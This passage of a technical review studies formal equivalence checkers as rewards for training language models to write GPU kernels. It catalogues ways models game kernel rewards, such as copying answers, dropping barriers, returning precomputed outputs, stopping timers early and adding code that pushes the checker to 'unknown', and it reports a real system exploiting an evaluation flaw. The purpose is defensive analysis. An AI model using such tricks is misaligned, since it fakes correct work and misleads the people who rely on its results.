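| The full speedup | 1.50 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Half the speedup | 1.43 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| A flat 0.45 | 1.40 | 0.96 | 0.45 |

If "unknown" earns no reward, the model learns to write code that the checker can handle instead of faster designs that it can't. If the checker is Dirigo, for example, the model would learn to avoid the warp barrier `__syncwarp`. With Volta, it would learn to avoid asynchronous copies, which the fastest kernels for current GPUs depend on.

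If "unknown" earns the full speedup reward, C gets the highest reward. The model is also rewarded for adding code that the checker can't handle. Adding a single harmless `__syncwarp` to a faulty program would change Dirigo's verdict from "inequivalent" to "unknown" and restore the full reward. If the model adds the instruction by chance in some attempts, training will make those attempts more common.

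A reward of half the speedup makes B more attractive than A, but C still earns the most. A fixed reward prevents this because a wrong program cannot earn more by being faster. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a reward with this structure. A kernel that compiles but fails a check earns 0.1, and an optional setting raises this to at most 0.45 for kernels that pass some of the checks. A kernel that passes every check earns between 0.5 and 4, depending on its speed. However fast it is, a kernel that fails a check therefore earns less than one that passes them all.

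With a fixed reward for "unknown", however, A again gets a higher reward than B. Any reward low enough to discourage C also does little to encourage fast kernels that the checker cannot handle. The only way to reward B without rewarding C is to improve the checker or add another one that supports B's features. For example, SentryWard could check kernels with asynchronous copies, and Racer could check kernels that divide the work differently from the reference.

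If the reward teaches a model to avoid control flow that depends on the data, this may do little harm in practice. Biberstein and colleagues point out that JAX and PyTorch's compiler already require programs without it. The checker's lack of support for particular instructions is a bigger problem, because it can exclude a fast kernel for reasons unrelated to the kernel's design.

Giving no reward for "unknown" can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning compares better attempts with worse ones, so a task on which every attempt earns zero has no effect. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) gives this as a reason to start from a model that already writes good kernels. But a stronger model doesn't help if the checker can't prove even correct kernels equivalent. ProofWright's equivalence proofs cover only element-wise operations, so a model rewarded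 only for those proofs might learn nothing about matrix multiplication.

The solver instability that Chatterjee and colleagues encountered would add noise to the reward. Two equally good kernels could earn very different rewards, and the model might learn coding styles that happen to suit one version of the solver.

### How models have gamed kernel rewards

Chatterjee and colleagues document a case in which a language model had to write a kernel that adds two vectors. The kernel copied the solution instead of computing it, and it passed both the compilation check and the unit tests. They say another common trick is to remove necessary synchronization, which makes a kernel faster and creates a race that may not show up in a test.

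Sakana AI, which published the archive that Dirigo was tested on, had a similar problem in 2025. It acknowledged that its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for faster kernels, had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A separate equivalence checker would have rejected any of these kernels that computed the wrong function, because it examines the kernel's code and doesn't rely on that check, but it would not have corrected a wrong time measurement.

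Mai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ave*, list other known shortcuts, including zeroed or precomputed outputs, calls to PyTorch and branches on values from the benchmark. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) adds loopholes in the time measurement. An equivalence proof would stop some of these tricks but not others:

| Trick | Result of an equivalence check |
|---|---|
| Return zeros or leave the output unwritten | Inequivalent |
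| Return an answer prepared for the test inputs | Inequivalent, because other inputs need other answers |
| Reuse a result that the reference left in memory | Inequivalent, if the checker treats the old contents as unknown |
| Remove a necessary barrier | The checker reports a race |
| Recognize benchmark inputs and treat them differently | Inequivalent, or unknown if the checker cannot follow a branch on data |
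| Call PyTorch's own operation instead of writing a kernel | Equivalent |
| Make the timer stop too early | Equivalent |

The call to PyTorch produces a correct result, so the checker is right to accept it, but the model hasn't written a kernel. *MusaCoder* (2026) trains a model to write kernels for Moore Threads GPUs. Its evaluator treats forbidden PyTorch calls and implausibly large speedups as failures, even if the output is correct.

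### Does a sound checker make the reward safe?

A sound checker's "equivalent" verdict covers only the behavior the checker represents. Rewarding a model for speed only when its code gets that verdict therefore still favors any shortcut that speeds up the code by changing behavior the checker leaves out, even if the code is then incorrect.

Calculating in 16 bits is one such shortcut, since the checkers ignore rounding. With Volta, skipping every thread block except the first is another.

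Fixed tensor sizes also let a model gain speed by removing checks that other sizes need. Suppose every training task uses 4,096 elements and the reference kernel includes the test `if (i < n)`. With 4,096 threads, the test is always true, so a candidate can leave it out and still be equivalent at that size. The candidate runs slightly faster, but with 5,000 elements and 8,192 threads it would write outside the tensor. The trainer can reduce this risk by also checking a size that the model doesn't know in advance.

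The reference and the task must also be correct. A bug in the reference would deny correct candidates their reward, and a flawed task, such as computing the mean of a softmax, would give a high reward to a kernel that returns a constant.

Volta, Racer, Dirigo and SentryWard all check PTX code, but the GPU runs machine code that NVIDIA's assembler produces from it. A proof about the PTX doesn't cover errors in that translation. If a candidate triggers an assembler bug that makes it faster, it would earn a higher reward. The ordinary tests might catch this because they run the machine code, so they are useful even when a proof is available.

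A kernel also needs CPU code to allocate memory and launch it. Racer checks only the GPU programs. Dirigo also covers the PyTorch operations and launches around them, and runs the program several times on different tensors to confirm that these steps stay the same. But the CPU code could still save each result and return it when it gets the same tensor again. If the timing test reuses its inputs, every run after the first would take almost no time, while Dirigo's runs, which use different tensors, would show an ordinary, correct kernel.

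The measured time can also be wrong even if every output is correct. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams. If the CPU code launches the kernel on one stream and the timer measures another, the timer may stop before the kernel has finished. To prevent timing errors, the trainer has to wait for all streams to finish, use fresh inputs and keep the candidate from accessing the timing code, since an equivalence checker does none of these things.

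One can reply that a reward doesn't have to be perfect. By the estimate above, Dirigo would remove a little over half of the faulty programs that KernelBench's test accepts, and full proofs would remove more. Dirigo catches errors that tests often miss, such as missing barriers and half-finished sums. Many of the remaining tricks have simpler remedies, such as a scan for 16-bit conversions or more careful timing.

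This is a good reason to use a checker, but the gain on an existing collection may not last through training. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts use one trick and another 2% use a second. A checker that catches only the first trick halves the number of wrong programs at the start. If the second trick still gets a higher reward than correct programs do, training will make it more common, and wrong programs could eventually outnumber correct ones. The lasting benefit depends on how hard the remaining tricks are to find and how much reward they bring.

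### What the checks would cost

A training step might use 64 tasks with 16 attempts each, for a total of 1,024 programs. Vu and Tan report that Racer took an average of 5.5 seconds on 38 kernels that it proved equivalent. At that rate, checking all 1,024 programs one after another would take about 1.6 hours. With one tensor dimension four times as large, the average rose to 30.3 seconds, so checking them all would take 8.6 hours.

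ProofWright takes about three minutes per kernel, or 51 hours for 1,024 kernels. That time goes mainly into annotating the kernel and proving it safe, so it does not produce an equivalence proof for every kernel.

Racer's averages include only proofs that finished, and failed attempts can take much longer. In its main evaluation, 146 of the 2,408 kernels (6%) timed out in at least one configuration. If 6% of the 1,024 checks ran for ten minutes before stopping, those checks would take 10 hours in total.

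The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. If each check uses one core, a server with 128 cores, like Vu and Tan's, could finish the 1.6 hours of work in about 44 seconds, provided the work divides evenly. But a single check that runs into a ten-minute limit would delay the whole step, so with enough cores, the time limit affects the step's duration more than the average check time does.

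A trainer could save more time by checking fewer programs. Like STOKE, it could call the solver only on programs that pass the tests, and add each counterexample to those tests. It could also skip programs that are no faster than the reference, since they earn little reward whatever the verdict. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest running ProofWright only every few iterations, on candidates that have passed the checks that need less compute.

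Dirigo's partial check found 93% of its 600 faulty programs within a minute and 97% within two, far less time than many full proofs would take. A trainer could therefore reward a candidate if a few randomly chosen locations are correct.

Whether this is enough depends on how a model can cheat. Suppose a candidate skips a fraction f of the output and its running time falls in proportion. Its speedup is 1/(1 − f), and it passes a check of n random locations with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Its average reward is therefore

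(1 − f)ⁿ / (1 − f) = (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹.

A correct program with no speedup gets a reward of 1. With n = 5, a candidate that skips half the output gets 1/16 on average, so this kind of cheating lowers the expected reward.

A wrong kernel can earn more reward than a correct one if a small error saves enough time. Suppose a kernel becomes 5% faster by no longer handling the edges, which makes 0.1% of its output wrong. It passes five random checks 99.5% of the time, so its average reward is about 1.045, compared with 1 for the correct kernel. The trainer would have to check at least 49 random locations to bring that average below 1. Dirigo's search order reduces the problem because it checks the edges early.

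### Formal verdicts in training so far

As of October 2026, no published training run for GPU kernels appears to use equivalence proofs as its reward. *Dr. Kernel*, *MusaCoder* and *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* all rely on running the code.

*LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the closest precedent, trains a language model for CPU compiler optimization using reinforcement learning guided by verification. Compiler code is an easier place to start because Alive2 already checks many short rewrites in under a second.

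Other work on CPU code either checks correctness with tests or does not train a model. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to speed up assembly code, using tests to check correctness. On a benchmark drawn from 8,072 programs, the model reached a 96.0% test pass rate and an average speedup of 1.47× over gcc at a high optimization setting. Some of the programs that passed may still be wrong on untested inputs.

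*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) describes how LLVM's developers judge correctness with Alive2 and speed with llvm-mca, which predicts how many processor cycles the new code needs. A reward could use the same two tools. Because llvm-mca analyzes the code without running it, a model could not cheat by interfering with a timer, but it could learn to exploit errors in the prediction.

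### Removing synchronization with SentryWard

Even without training a model, a program can search for faster kernels and keep only those that a verifier accepts. *SentryWard* tried this on 95 kernels that had already passed its synchronization, race and resource checks. Its search went through each kernel from start to finish, tried deleting each barrier, wait and similar operation, and kept a deletion if the kernel still passed all three checks.

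The search removed synchronization from 83 of the 95 kernels. It eliminated 37.7% of all synchronization points, weighted by how often the kernels executed them, including 52.2% of those outside loops and 32.9% of those inside. On an NVIDIA B200 GPU, the running time of the 83 kernels fell by up to 15%, but the median reduction was 1.0%, and 30 kernels improved by less than 0.5%. Evidently, either most of the deleted operations took little time or the threads would have waited somewhere else anyway.

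The search didn't compare the kernels' formulas again. This wasn't necessary for barriers and waits because a kernel that stays free of races without them must still give its original result, as with GPURepair.

Each deletion is known to be safe only in the configuration that SentryWard checked. In the matrix multiplication from the section on asynchronous copies, the wait for "empty" prevents new tiles from overwriting old ones that are still in use. The wait is unnecessary when K is 64, because there is only one pair of tiles, but deleting it would cause a race when K is 128. To make such mistakes less likely, SentryWard's developers chose shapes that exercise each kernel's general pattern, but the checks cannot rule out mistakes for other shapes.

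### Ave's feedback to a coding agent

While a language model optimizes a kernel, Ave gives it the results of a formal check. The model writes in Ave's kernel language and labels the numbers in a tensor, for example with their row or column. The compiler tracks these labels as the numbers move through memory, and an SMT solver checks statements about the labels.

An attention kernel multiplies numbers from a query by the matching numbers from a key. Both numbers must belong to the same attention head and the same position in their vectors, so an assertion in the code requires their labels to match at each multiplication. In one example from Mai and colleagues, the model moved the keys to shared memory but read them back in the wrong arrangement. The kernel compiled, but the solver reported a mismatch for thread 0 and gave the exact positions, whereas a failed test would only have shown that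 the output was wrong. In the next round, the model changed the arrangement, and the kernel passed every check.

Ave also turns each attempt into a reward:

R = C + I + U + Δ.

C is 1 if the kernel compiles, I is the fraction of assertions that hold, and U is 1 if all the tests pass. Δ is the fractional reduction in running time relative to the best kernel so far, counted only if every check succeeds. A kernel that passes everything and cuts the best time from 10 to 8 milliseconds earns 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 3.2. One that compiles but fails a quarter of its assertions earns 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and Ave doesn't run its tests.

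A kernel gains less than one point from Δ however fast it appears to be, which limits the benefit of faking a speedup, but a slow kernel can lose any number of points. For example, a correct kernel that takes 25 milliseconds instead of 10 has Δ = −1.5 and receives a reward of 1.5, less than the 1.75 that the faulty kernel received. This ranking doesn't affect which kernel Ave returns, because Ave keeps only valid kernels that are faster than the current best.

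The reward changes the model's instructions for the next round, but not its weights. The model writes the assertions itself, based on templates, and a trivially true assertion counts as much as a useful one. Training a model's weights on this reward could therefore teach it to add meaningless assertions.

Ave doesn't try to prove equivalence. A kernel could pair all the right numbers and then apply the wrong formula to them, and only the tests could catch that error. Mai and colleagues also inspected the kernels by hand for known ways of gaming the reward, but they acknowledge that neither the inspection nor the assertions will find every trick.

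Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Ave wrote kernels for AMD's MI300X GPU that reached 89% to 99% of the speed of the best hand-optimized libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few specialized subnetworks. For matrix multiplication, it reached 89% at an average cost of $6.49 per problem, while the best of the four other agent systems compared reached 55%. The assertions alone may not explain this difference, because Ave also has its own language and a collection of expert optimization advice.
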